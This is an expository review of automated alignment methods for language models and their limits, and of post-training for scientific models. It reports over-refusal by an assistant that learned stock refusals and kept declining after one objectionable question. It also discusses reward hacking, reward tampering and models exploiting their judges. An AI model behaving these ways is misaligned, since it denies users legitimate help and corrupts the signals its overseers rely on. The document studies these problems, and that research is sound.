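# Automated alignment of large language models and its application to specialised scientific models

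## Automated alignment and how surveys classify its methods

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns facts, languages and skills from a huge body of text. A pretrained model makes a poor assistant because it may continue a question with another question instead of answering it. Alignment is the later training that gets the model to behave as its developers and users intend.

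Early alignment training relied mainly on people, who wrote example answers or marked which of two answers was better. Automated alignment replaces most of this labelling with signals from a second language model, the model's own judgement, a program that checks answers, or a simulated environment. In their survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe the goal as good alignment with minimal human intervention, but they still regard human oversight of the outcome as crucial.

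### Training with human feedback

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers to many questions. If the question is how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, a person might write that the user should blot the stain, rinse it in cold water, soak the shirt in detergent and only then wash it. Writing good answers takes time and some knowledge. Comparing answers is easier, so developers also collect preference data, in which an annotator marks the better of two replies from the model, such as one recommending cold water and another recommending a hot iron.

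Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses both kinds of data. It typically has three steps, as Cao and colleagues describe it: SFT, the training of a reward model, and reinforcement learning. The reward model is a separate network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. A common way to fit it to preference data is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a person prefers answer A:

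P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the cold-water answer scores 2.0 and the hot-iron answer 0.5, the formula gives a probability of about 82% that an annotator picks the cold-water answer. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the annotators' actual choices. In the reinforcement learning step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shorter route that skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the preference pairs.

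Even standard reinforcement learning from human feedback is partly automated, because people label only a sample of answers and the reward model extrapolates from those labels to score new ones. Cao and colleagues include it in their survey for that reason. They also treat the quality of the reward model as a limit on how good the final model can be.

A reward model only approximates what people want. If annotators lean towards longer answers, the reward model learns to favour length, and the advice about removing the stain from the shirt gets longer without getting better. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *AI Alignment*, a broad survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), cites evidence that more capable systems exploit a badly specified reward more. In an extreme form, reward tampering, the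 system interferes with the process that produces the reward. Every automated signal is also a proxy, so all of them have the same problem.

Even with a perfect reward, a system can keep its skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. Ji and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from reward hacking. In their example, an agent in the video game CoinRun learned to run to the end of a level and kept doing so after the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere.

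### Why human labels became a bottleneck

Cost is the simpler half of the problem. Example answers and preference pairs both need careful annotators working to high standards, and Cao and colleagues argue, without giving cost figures, that useful labels become more expensive as models improve. They reason that once a model writes better than ordinary annotators, which many studies had already found in some respects, those annotators can teach it little, and developers must hire rarer and more expensive people.

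The other half is judgement. Most adults can tell whether advice about a wine stain is sensible, but few can tell whether a proposed route for synthesising a molecule would work, and a confident wrong answer may well look better to them than a hesitant right one. Human labels have flaws even on easier material. Ji and colleagues mention inconsistency between annotators, biases from cultural background and deliberate bias, and they expect these problems to get worse on tasks that people find hard to evaluate.

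Scalable oversight is the name for the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot judge reliably unaided. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence*, take over an older definition, which concerns those aspects of a system's objectives that are too costly or impractical to evaluate often during training. They also write the aim as an inequality:

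E[Align(B(A, X, S), O)] ≥ τ

Here A is the AI system, X an input drawn from the range of inputs it will meet, S the set of supervision signals, and B the resulting behaviour. O is the objective, and Align measures how well the behaviour fits it. The average fit has to reach a threshold τ. The inequality only organises these terms, since it leaves open how to compute Align when nobody can judge the behaviour. It does help locate the main challenge, which Kim and colleagues place in S, because the supervision signals have to improve as the system does.

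Automation largely solves the problem of labelling cost, because a language model can label a million comparisons for a small fraction of what people would charge. The lower cost does not make those labels more likely to be right on questions that no available person can check. Cao and colleagues ask for a signal that can both replace human preferences and stay effective as models advance.

### A broad and a narrow sense of alignment

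The word "alignment" covers two different aims in this literature. Cao and colleagues begin with human intentions and values, and with the common standard that a model should be helpful, harmless and honest. A footnote in their chapter on inductive bias defines alignment much more broadly, as "the post training process rather than steering the models", and says they expect the model to become continuously more helpful. Under this definition, teaching a model to solve maths problems or call software tools is alignment, and the survey covers dozens of such projects.

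Ji and colleagues hold that alignment concerns the objectives of AI systems more than their capabilities, and they name robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality as its four goals. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest vocabulary. It distinguishes functional alignment (doing tasks accurately and reliably) from normative alignment (safety, ethics, law and the preferences of individual users).

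Safety alignment, the narrow sense of the term, means that a model refuses harmful requests, is honest and does not act against its users or the public. It overlaps with general helpfulness but does not follow from it. Training that makes a model more accurate about toxic chemistry counts as progress in the broad sense, but it also makes the model more dangerous unless the model learns when to refuse. The evidence that an automated method "aligns" a model is often a score on maths or coding tasks, so such claims need careful reading.

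### Four sources of the signal

Cao and colleagues sort methods by where the training signal comes from, and arrive at four families.

| Family | Source of the signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive bias | The model itself, plus an assumption about when its output is good | The model solves a maths problem many times and trains on the solutions that reach the most common answer |
| Behaviour imitation | Another model's answers or preferences | GPT-4 answers a large set of instructions, and a smaller model trains on the answers |
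| Model feedback | Scores, verdicts or criticisms from another model | A language model ranks pairs of answers in place of annotators, and a reward model learns from the rankings |
| Environment feedback | Tools, simulations or the wider society | A model that writes code trains on whether its programs pass unit tests |

Imitation takes two forms, distillation and weak-to-strong alignment. In distillation, a strong, well-aligned model teaches a weaker one through its answers or its preferences between answers. Language models now also write many of the instructions the teacher answers. They generate new instructions from a few human examples, rewrite existing ones to make them harder, or take a passage of human text and guess what instruction it could be a response to. Cao and colleagues note that the teacher limits how capable the student can become, and that the student picks up the teacher's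 biases along with its skills. In weak-to-strong alignment, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are.

Model feedback takes several forms. A reward model returns a number. A verifier, which is a program or model that judges whether an answer is correct, can return a yes or no, which suits mathematics. Outcome verifiers check only the final answer, so they accept solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. Process verifiers check each step, but they need labels for each step, which are expensive to collect from people. Researchers have therefore begun to generate these labels automatically, for instance by having a model complete the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A critic model produces written criticism. Cao and colleagues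 found that researchers had mostly used such criticism to fix individual outputs and seldom in training.

Environment feedback is the loosest family. It includes compilers, search engines, robots in simulated rooms, and simulated societies in which language models play characters who discuss moral questions. It also includes projects that ask members of the public to draft principles for an AI system, which would ordinarily count as human input. Cao and colleagues group these together because each signal comes from the surroundings in which the model will operate. They worry about how these settings differ from real ones. A simulated room allows far fewer actions than a real one, simulated societies usually have fixed social norms, and the public consultations they reviewed had at most a few thousand participants.

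The four families overlap. Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and compares answers according to written principles, appears under inductive bias, model feedback and environment feedback. Aligner, which trains one model to correct another's answers, appears both as teaching by a stronger model and as supervision by a weaker one. The overlap does little harm as long as nobody treats the families as exclusive, and the classification is still useful for asking where information about good behaviour enters a given method.

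### Five assumptions that let a model improve itself

Methods in the inductive bias family rely on assumptions that guide what a learner concludes from its data. Cao and colleagues identify five such biases that allow a language model to improve with no outside signal. In all five, the model uses extra computation when answering to produce better answers than it would give immediately, and training then makes those better answers the default.

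Uncertainty comes first because other assumptions depend on it. Pretrained models tend to be well calibrated under suitable prompts, meaning that answers they assign a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Their confidence is then a usable sign of correctness, as is how often they reach the same answer. Self-consistency samples many chains of reasoning for the same problem and takes the most common final answer, and a follow-up method trains the model on the chains that agreed. However, alignment training damages calibration. Refusals take some of the probability previously assigned to doubtful answers, and training on the expected format and on known answers makes the model overconfident. Repeatedly training a model on its own most probable outputs pushes the probabilities further towards the extremes, narrows the range of answers and weakens the signal that the training relies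 on. Cao and colleagues suggest sampling more randomly, or filtering out examples that would only repeat what the model already does.

In self-judgement, the model acts as its own annotator. It may compare two of its answers, score one answer on a five-point scale, list an answer's faults, or rewrite the answer to address them. Developers can then train on the rewritten answers or turn the scores into preference pairs. This works only if the model judges accurately, so calibration matters here too. Cao and colleagues also point out that some reported gains from self-correction may owe more to the use of a stronger model, or to correct answers that the experimenters already had.

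In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. A handful of sample conversations is enough to make a pretrained model act somewhat like an assistant. Context distillation makes the effect permanent. The model generates answers with the examples in its prompt, and developers then train it to give the same answers without them. Meta used the technique in aligning Llama 2. One research team turned a base model into a usable assistant, Dromedary, using 16 hand-written rules and very little annotation. However, nobody fully understands how in-context learning works, and distillation can also train its errors and biases into the model.

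Task decomposition rests on the hypothesis, called factored cognition, that a hard task can be split into pieces that copies of the model solve separately. Iterated distillation and amplification is a training scheme based on this hypothesis. The copies together produce a better result than one model could (amplification), the model learns to produce that result directly (distillation), and the cycle repeats. Cao and colleagues give the peer review of their own survey as an example of a task whose human labels would take months to collect. The scheme has had partial success with summaries of whole books and with complex bugs in code. It assumes that finding the right pieces is not the hardest part of the task and that small errors do not accumulate when the pieces are recombined, and it could fail if either assumption is wrong. Cao and colleagues consider both assumptions hard to prove or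 refute and ask for more experiments.

In self-play, a model learns by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did to master the board game Go. With language models, one common arrangement pairs a generator with a judge. The judge's instructions stay the same while the generator trains against them, so the generator may end up hacking the reward. Another arrangement treats human reference answers as wins and the model's own answers as losses. This removes the need for a judge, but an answer better than the reference still counts as a loss. In debate, two models argue before a judge. The hope is that a finished debate will be easier to judge, as in Go, where even experts may be unsure who is ahead halfway through a game but a novice can usually tell at the end.

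Cao and colleagues see two advantages in this family of methods. It needs no extra labels, and it might let models go beyond what people know. The first is clearly true, but I am more cautious about the second because the five assumptions are themselves empirical claims about models, and they are hardest to test on problems where people cannot check the answers.

### Three questions about why it works

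Cao and colleagues raise three questions that underlie the taxonomy and leave them partly open. The first is what alignment training changes in a model. One influential answer, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that knowledge and ability come almost entirely from pretraining, and that alignment only teaches the model which style and format to use with users. The second is why self-feedback works. Models may hold knowledge that they can use for criticism but not for writing, or the ability to judge may grow out of the ability to follow instructions; sceptics suspect that much of the apparent benefit is illusory. The third is why weak supervision can work. The usual explanation is that a strong pretrained model already has the relevant ability and needs only rough guidance to use it, though nobody has established the limits of what generalises in this way.

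Whether alignment changes more than style matters for scientific models. If post-training affected only style, it could not make a general model competent in chemistry, and the model would have to learn the chemistry in pretraining. Cao and colleagues note that most of the evidence for the superficial view comes from ordinary conversation and standard language tasks. Some studies of training within a single field found real gains in that field, which suggests that post-training can add knowledge as well as change style.

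### Other ways of dividing the field

Surveys can classify methods by source or by several other criteria, each of which reveals different things about them. For example, each scheme would put a model that learns to write code from unit tests in a different category.

Ji and colleagues divide the field by stage of work. Forward alignment trains a system to be aligned, and includes learning from feedback and learning to cope with new conditions. Backward alignment gathers evidence about whether the training succeeded and governs the system accordingly, through safety evaluations, interpretability research, company practice and regulation. Training on unit tests is forward alignment, and an audit of the finished model is backward alignment. Almost everything in the survey by Cao and colleagues is forward alignment. Other work has adopted the terms, including *AI Alignment Strategies from a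 Risk Perspective* (2025), which describes backward alignment as measures that limit harm even when a system is imperfectly aligned. The distinction helps identify a risk in automated methods. If one language model supplies the training signal and a closely related model grades the result, the evaluation misses the same problems as the training.

Kim and colleagues use the term "superalignment" for the supervision and governance of AI systems that surpass people in all tasks. They distinguish supervision, which supplies signals good enough to keep improving the system, from governance, which keeps the system harmless. Their review covers weak-to-strong generalisation, debate, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and sandwiching. Sandwiching is more an experimental design than a training method. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than lay people but worse than experts,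 test whether lay people can get good work out of it, and have the experts check the results. Unit tests and compilers do not clearly fit this scheme, because they are neither weaker supervisors nor debaters. The chief danger Kim and colleagues see is that the main system can learn to exploit any helper system that takes part in training, which applies equally to compilers and language models.

Pan and colleagues classify methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, or nearly so, by when they intervene. Before decoding, developers can rewrite the prompt, add examples or screen out malicious requests. One such method, URIAL, used three examples and a single system prompt and performed comparably to fine-tuning. During decoding, developers can adjust the probabilities of the next word, for instance by adding the difference between an aligned and an unaligned version of a smaller model.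 After decoding, they can filter or correct the output, and a tool that runs unit tests and discards failing programs would belong here. These methods are low-cost, can work with closed models and are less likely to overwrite what the model knows. However, long prompts run into length limits, many decoding methods need access to the model's internals, and prompt-based fixes often fail to carry over from one setting to another. Where model weights are public, anyone can also run the model without the added prompt or filter and get the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

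The most recent scheme, from *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), sorts methods by the form of the feedback, which can be ordinal (this answer is better than that one), cardinal (seven out of ten) or linguistic (an edit or a written comment). It also sorts them by other dimensions, including the feedback's source (people's explicit labels, their behaviour, a model or a checkable environment) and its granularity (from the final outcome to single steps). Unit tests, for example, are feedback from a checkable environment and normally judge the outcome. This finer classification reveals losses of detail that a list of sources would not. Developers often pay for detailed criticism but reduce it to one number before training, or train a model on each step of its reasoning but measure only whether the final answer was right.

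The same survey includes a small experiment on HelpSteer3, a public set of preference data with scores and written comments. The experiment used a simple classifier to predict the majority's choice between two answers from individual annotators' feedback. Most of the information came from the annotators' preferences alone, and scores and comments added little. This is less surprising given that the majority's choice is itself a tally of those preferences. Comments were more useful for other purposes, such as predicting how strongly an annotator preferred one answer. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* also cautions that, when feedback is checkable, models can exploit gaps in the checker, and a higher score may reflect reasoning that the base model could already do.

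### Specialised models

A domain-specialised model is a language model trained further for one field, such as chemistry, biology or medicine. Developers use three main methods, often in combination. Continued pretraining keeps the original task of predicting text but uses the field's literature and data. Fine-tuning trains the model on questions and worked answers from the field. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems from the field and is rewarded for good solutions.

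*A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples of each and their scale. SciGLM, a model for several sciences, was fine-tuned on 254,000 instruction examples. NatureLM was pretrained on 143 billion tokens (word fragments or similar units) and then trained on 45.1 million pairs of instructions and responses. Intern-S1 underwent continued pretraining on 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific data, then reinforcement learning that mixed several kinds of reward. It did well on tasks such as predicting the conditions for a chemical reaction.

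A lack of good data limits the alignment of scientific models. A person can judge a conversational reply in a minute, but finding out how the body absorbs a drug takes an experiment, so data sets on the absorption and toxicity of drug candidates often have only hundreds or thousands of entries. Computed estimates can fill part of the gap. CrossDocked holds 22.5 million positions of small molecules in the binding pockets of proteins, all estimated by a docking program, whereas PDBBind includes only complexes with a measured binding strength. The measurements are more reliable but fewer, so developers who want more data have to decide how far to trust the program's estimates. They face a similar choice with step-by-step scientific solutions, since several collections come from existing reasoning models without extensive checking by experts.

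Scientific modellers use "align" in the broad sense. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* describes post-training as a way to align a pretrained model with the problem-solving styles and workflows of scientific practice, so that it follows instructions and explains itself as a physicist or a biologist would. The survey gives little space to safety. It lists ChemSafetyBench, which tests the safety of a model's answers about chemical experiments, among the chemistry benchmarks. A closing paragraph on ethics covers fair access, credit and accountability for discoveries, and the environmental impact of training. The post-training chapter covers six sciences but has no part on teaching models to refuse dangerous requests.

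The surveys of alignment contain little on chemistry, biology or medicine. Cao and colleagues discuss imitation for mathematics, coding and software agents, and mention autonomous chemistry experiments only in their conclusion, as a sign of what AI research might become. Ji and colleagues divide alignment into four areas, none of which is specific to specialised models. Kim and colleagues chart applications in reasoning, vision and code, and mention healthcare models as an example of narrow AI. Pan and colleagues include a suitable category, task-specific alignment, but place it in the functional half of their classification, so safety in a specialised field falls under a separate heading.

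*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* takes the most definite position on specialised fields. It argues that its classification applies to them without modification, because a preference or a score has the same structure whatever the subject, and only the kinds of feedback that are practical to collect will vary. The survey later lists as a limitation that the scheme leaves out the particulars of individual fields, including safety-critical ones. Both statements can be true, because a training algorithm handles a toxicologist's score and a shopper's score in the same way, but the toxicologist is harder to find and a mistake in the score can do much more harm.

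## Constitutional AI: training on a model's own judgements

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model criticises, rewrites and compares answers according to a short list of written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used it to make an assistant harmless without any human labels marking answers as harmful. This is alignment in the narrow sense of safety. Later methods apply the same idea to alignment in the broad sense, such as summarising text and following instructions.

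Anthropic had already trained an assistant on human judgements of harm, but it became evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded stock refusals. It often declined to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable question it could go on refusing for the rest of the conversation. Nobody can work out the overall objective by reading tens of thousands of comparisons, so the labels were also harder to interpret and criticise than a list of principles would be.

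People still supplied the principles, a few worked examples, many of the harmful prompts and all the comparisons of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles, 16 for each phase of training, ad hoc.

### Criticism and revision

The process starts with a model trained with human feedback solely to be helpful, so it will assist with almost any request. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then receives a fixed instruction to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It writes that breaking into the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. A second instruction has the model rewrite its answer, and the new version advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble. The original request and the rewritten answer form one training example.

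Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of criticism and revision on each of 182,831 harmful prompts, with a principle drawn at random for each round. A language model had written about three quarters of the prompts. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions still improved the responses. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Large models did almost as well when they rewrote their responses without criticising them first, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the instruction to remove harmful content. Bai and colleagues kept the criticisms partly because they may make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

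### Comparisons and reinforcement learning

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. For the wifi request, suppose answer A is a curt refusal, while answer B explains the objection and suggests asking the neighbour for the password. A feedback model, usually a pretrained model without further tuning, receives both answers and a randomly chosen principle. One such principle is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The training program records the probability that the feedback model assigns to each answer, say 30% for A and 70% for B.

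These probabilities are the training targets for a preference model (another name for a reward model). It learned from 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning against the preference model then proceeds as in RLHF.

Training on the feedback model's probabilities worked much better than training on its bare verdicts. However, when the model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the direction of each judgement but discards most of its strength.

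### The comparison with human feedback

Crowdworkers tested the assistants by chatting with two models at once and picking the better answer to each message. Bai and colleagues converted more than 18,000 of these choices into Elo scores, which come from chess and are meaningful only relative to each other. The assistant trained with AI feedback was almost never evasive and, at a given level of helpfulness, was less harmful than the one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

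The crowdworkers in this test had instructions to prefer a thoughtful explanation to an evasive refusal when both were equally harmless, but the human-feedback assistant had learned from older labels by workers who did not have that instruction. Some of its deficit therefore reflects a change in what the developers wanted. Written principles make such changes easier, since developers can edit a sentence instead of collecting the labels again, but the difference in instructions weakens the evidence that the AI judge was better than people at the same job.

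Too much training also made the assistant harsh towards users who asked harmful questions, or led it to add stock reassurance that the user was valued and cared for, whether or not it suited the question.

### AI labels against human labels

Constitutional AI changed several things at once, so it could not isolate the effect of replacing human labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, tested that effect more directly. The researchers trained one copy of a small model (PaLM 2 Extra-Small) on human preferences and another on preferences from a much larger model (PaLM 2 Large), and kept the rest of the process the same. People then compared the two models' outputs with each other and with those of a supervised fine-tuning baseline.

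| Task and measure | AI feedback | Human feedback | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the baseline | 71% | 73% | n/a |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the baseline | 63% | 64% | n/a |
| Harmless dialogue: share of answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

The difference between AI and human feedback was statistically significant on harmlessness but not on the first two tasks. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone.

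The labeller did not have to be larger than the model it trained. When the two were the same size, the trained model still beat the baseline on summaries 68% of the time. A simpler variant omits the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the labeller rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeller assigns to each. On helpful dialogue, the labeller and the starting model were the same network, so the model was trained on its own judgements, and the trained version beat the baseline 66% of the time.

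Larger labellers agreed with people more often. Agreement on summaries was 62.7% for the smallest model, 73.8% for the middle one and 78.0% for the largest. Lee and colleagues measured the 78% only on pairs where the annotator was very confident, so it is less impressive than it looks beside the 73–77% rate at which people in the original data set agreed with one another. The smallest model's labels were only slightly better than chance but still gave a useful training signal.

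### Self-rewarding language models

In both studies, the judge's abilities stayed fixed while the assistant improved. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether one model could improve at both answering and judging. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of five, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, then trained the next model on these preference pairs using direct preference optimisation.

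| Model | Data added | Agreement with human rankings | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,200 example answers | 65.1% | n/a |
| Round 1 | 1,630 example evaluations | 78.7% | 9.9% |
| Round 2 | 3,964 self-judged pairs | 80.4% | 15.4% |
| Round 3 | 6,942 self-judged pairs | 81.7% | 20.4% |

The model became a slightly better judge without further training in judging. Its agreement rose by 13.6 points after training on example evaluations, which Yuan and colleagues had filtered using human rankings, and by another 3 points over the two rounds of self-training.

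The rising win rates should also be treated with some caution, because GPT-4 decided who won and the average answer became 2.3 times as long between rounds 1 and 3. A blind human evaluation gave results in the same direction, but it covered only 50 prompts and the researchers did the judging themselves. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were slight, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the same rounds. Yuan and colleagues did not evaluate safety, and they expected the improvement to level off eventually.

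### Principles and judges in current practice

AI judges have since been used for more than preference labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how their use spread from comparing pairs of answers to evaluating models, and then to grading answers against rubrics, which allows reinforcement learning on tasks without a checkable answer. The medical model Baichuan-M2 (discussed below) was trained with graders of this kind. Anthropic now publishes its written principles for Claude models as a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. PolicyAlign (see the section on SoSBench) applies written policies to scientific models.

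*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. The important questions are then how closely the two probabilities agree and how any difference affects later training. Some of the newest work tries to correct the difference by combining many cheap AI labels with a small number of careful human ones.

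### Confidence as a signal, and how training damages it

Self-judgement adds no new information to training, so it is not obvious why it should work. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Training on this reward makes the model favour answers to which it already assigned high probability, which helps if those answers tend to be right but otherwise entrenches mistakes.

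Pretrained models often meet this condition, since they tend to be well calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), also from Anthropic, found that models could estimate with encouraging accuracy the probability that their own answers were true. Their estimates improved when they first saw several of their own attempts. This supports using a pretrained model as the judge in Constitutional AI.

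Alignment training makes a model's confidence a less reliable signal of whether its answer is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% sure of a group of answers and gets 75% of them right, the error for that group is 15 percentage points. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured errors of 14–20 percentage points in several models after preference training. They attribute these errors to preference collapse, in which a model trained on a question where 70% of people prefer one answer can learn to choose that answer nearly every time. This tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts almost all its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

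Xiao and colleagues reduced the errors to between 2.4% and 6.5% by fine-tuning the aligned models on questions from a particular field, with training that also penalised miscalibration. This method needs questions with known answers, which are outside information that training on a model's own judgements was meant to avoid. Past a certain point, raising accuracy also makes calibration worse.

Common evaluation methods make the problem worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

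### The gap between checking and generating

The usual argument for self-judgement is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a quantity that they could measure. The generation–verification gap is the improvement in average quality when a model's answers pass through its own filter:

gap = quality of the answers the model keeps − quality of all its answers

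If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 70% of those it keeps are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the percentage of all answers that are wrong. On a single problem with these figures, it would be 10 divided by 40, or 25%.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from pretrained models of many sizes and had each model score its own answers. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had no gap or a negative one, so filtering their answers by these scores did not help or made the results worse. When larger models explained their reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, because better models have fewer mistakes left to catch.

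They also let one model check another. The gap widened with a more capable checker and narrowed with a more capable generator, whose mistakes are harder to spot. A fixed judge will therefore become less useful as the models it trains improve.

Repeating the process soon stopped helping. In models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate regardless of size. The answers also became less varied. A single attempt was more likely to be correct, but a large set of attempts was less likely to include a correct answer, possibly because the model had filtered out correct answers that it rarely produced and failed to recognise. In two of the models, part of the first-round improvement came only from learning the required answer format.

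### Failed self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a more direct use of self-judgement, in which a model reviews its answer and then tries again, and found that this lowered accuracy. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school maths problems after two rounds of review. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on common-sense questions after one round, because many of the wrong options were superficially relevant and asking the model to reconsider made it more likely to choose them.

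Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it never changed a right answer. Others had compared methods that used different amounts of computation. Three copies of a model debating over two rounds produced nine answers in all and answered 83.0% of the maths problems correctly, while a majority vote over nine separate answers got 88.2% right.

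These are 2023 models, and the size of the drops may not carry over to newer ones. Constitutional AI depends less on the model's judgement, because telling a model to remove harmful content from its answer to a harmful request nearly always calls for the right kind of change, even if the accompanying criticism is poor. When a model is told to review a sum, the instruction doesn't indicate whether the sum is wrong, so the model has to judge that itself.

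### Biases in AI judges

AI judges can respond to things unrelated to an answer's quality, such as the order in which the answers appear. Lee and colleagues found that this position bias was worst in small models, and dealt with it by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. In Song and colleagues' tournaments, judges chose the first answer 56% of the time on average, a bias they considered tolerable.

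A bias towards longer answers is harder to correct, because a longer answer is sometimes better. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, training on either AI or human feedback made summaries longer, though the trained models still beat the baseline after a correction for length. On the Stanford Human Preferences data set, neither kind of feedback gave a meaningful improvement after the same correction. Human annotators evidently share this bias, so replacing them with a model does not remove it.

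A model that judges its own answers is also biased towards them. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score for every model was 10. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. Swapping the order of two answers does not reduce this bias when the judge wrote both.

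The wording of the judge's instructions can matter more than any of these. Yuan and colleagues' baseline agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time with a scale that awarded points one at a time, but only 26.6% of the time with a different five-point scale.

### The over-optimisation law

Every judge makes some mistakes, and a model trained against a judge tends to learn to exploit them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly this happens. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to provide the "gold" score that training is meant to improve. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised the language model against a proxy.

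The amount of optimisation is a distance, d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it began. Gao and colleagues studied reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score R followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

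Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets the initial gain and β sets how strongly errors in the proxy lower the score. The curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy's own score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β).

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75, because the extra searching mostly finds answers whose proxy scores are too high.

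Larger reward models delay the decline. Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and β fell smoothly as it grew. If β drops to 0.2 in the example, the peak rises to 1.25 and comes at about 1,400 answers. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from the training and peaked at almost the same distance.

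The formulas also suggest that replacing the reward model during training helps. If k fresh reward models each cover an equal share of the distance, the predicted gold score under reinforcement learning rises by βd log k. This assumes that each new reward model is trained on new gold labels. A self-rewarding model updates its judge every round but has no such labels, so it may not get the same benefit.

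Later measurements broadly support these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, so removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. They argue that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

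√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller holds back the gain, so developers should let the model move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the data grows. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 95–99% of the variation in peak scores. For the smallest proxies, the data could not distinguish it from a plain logarithm.

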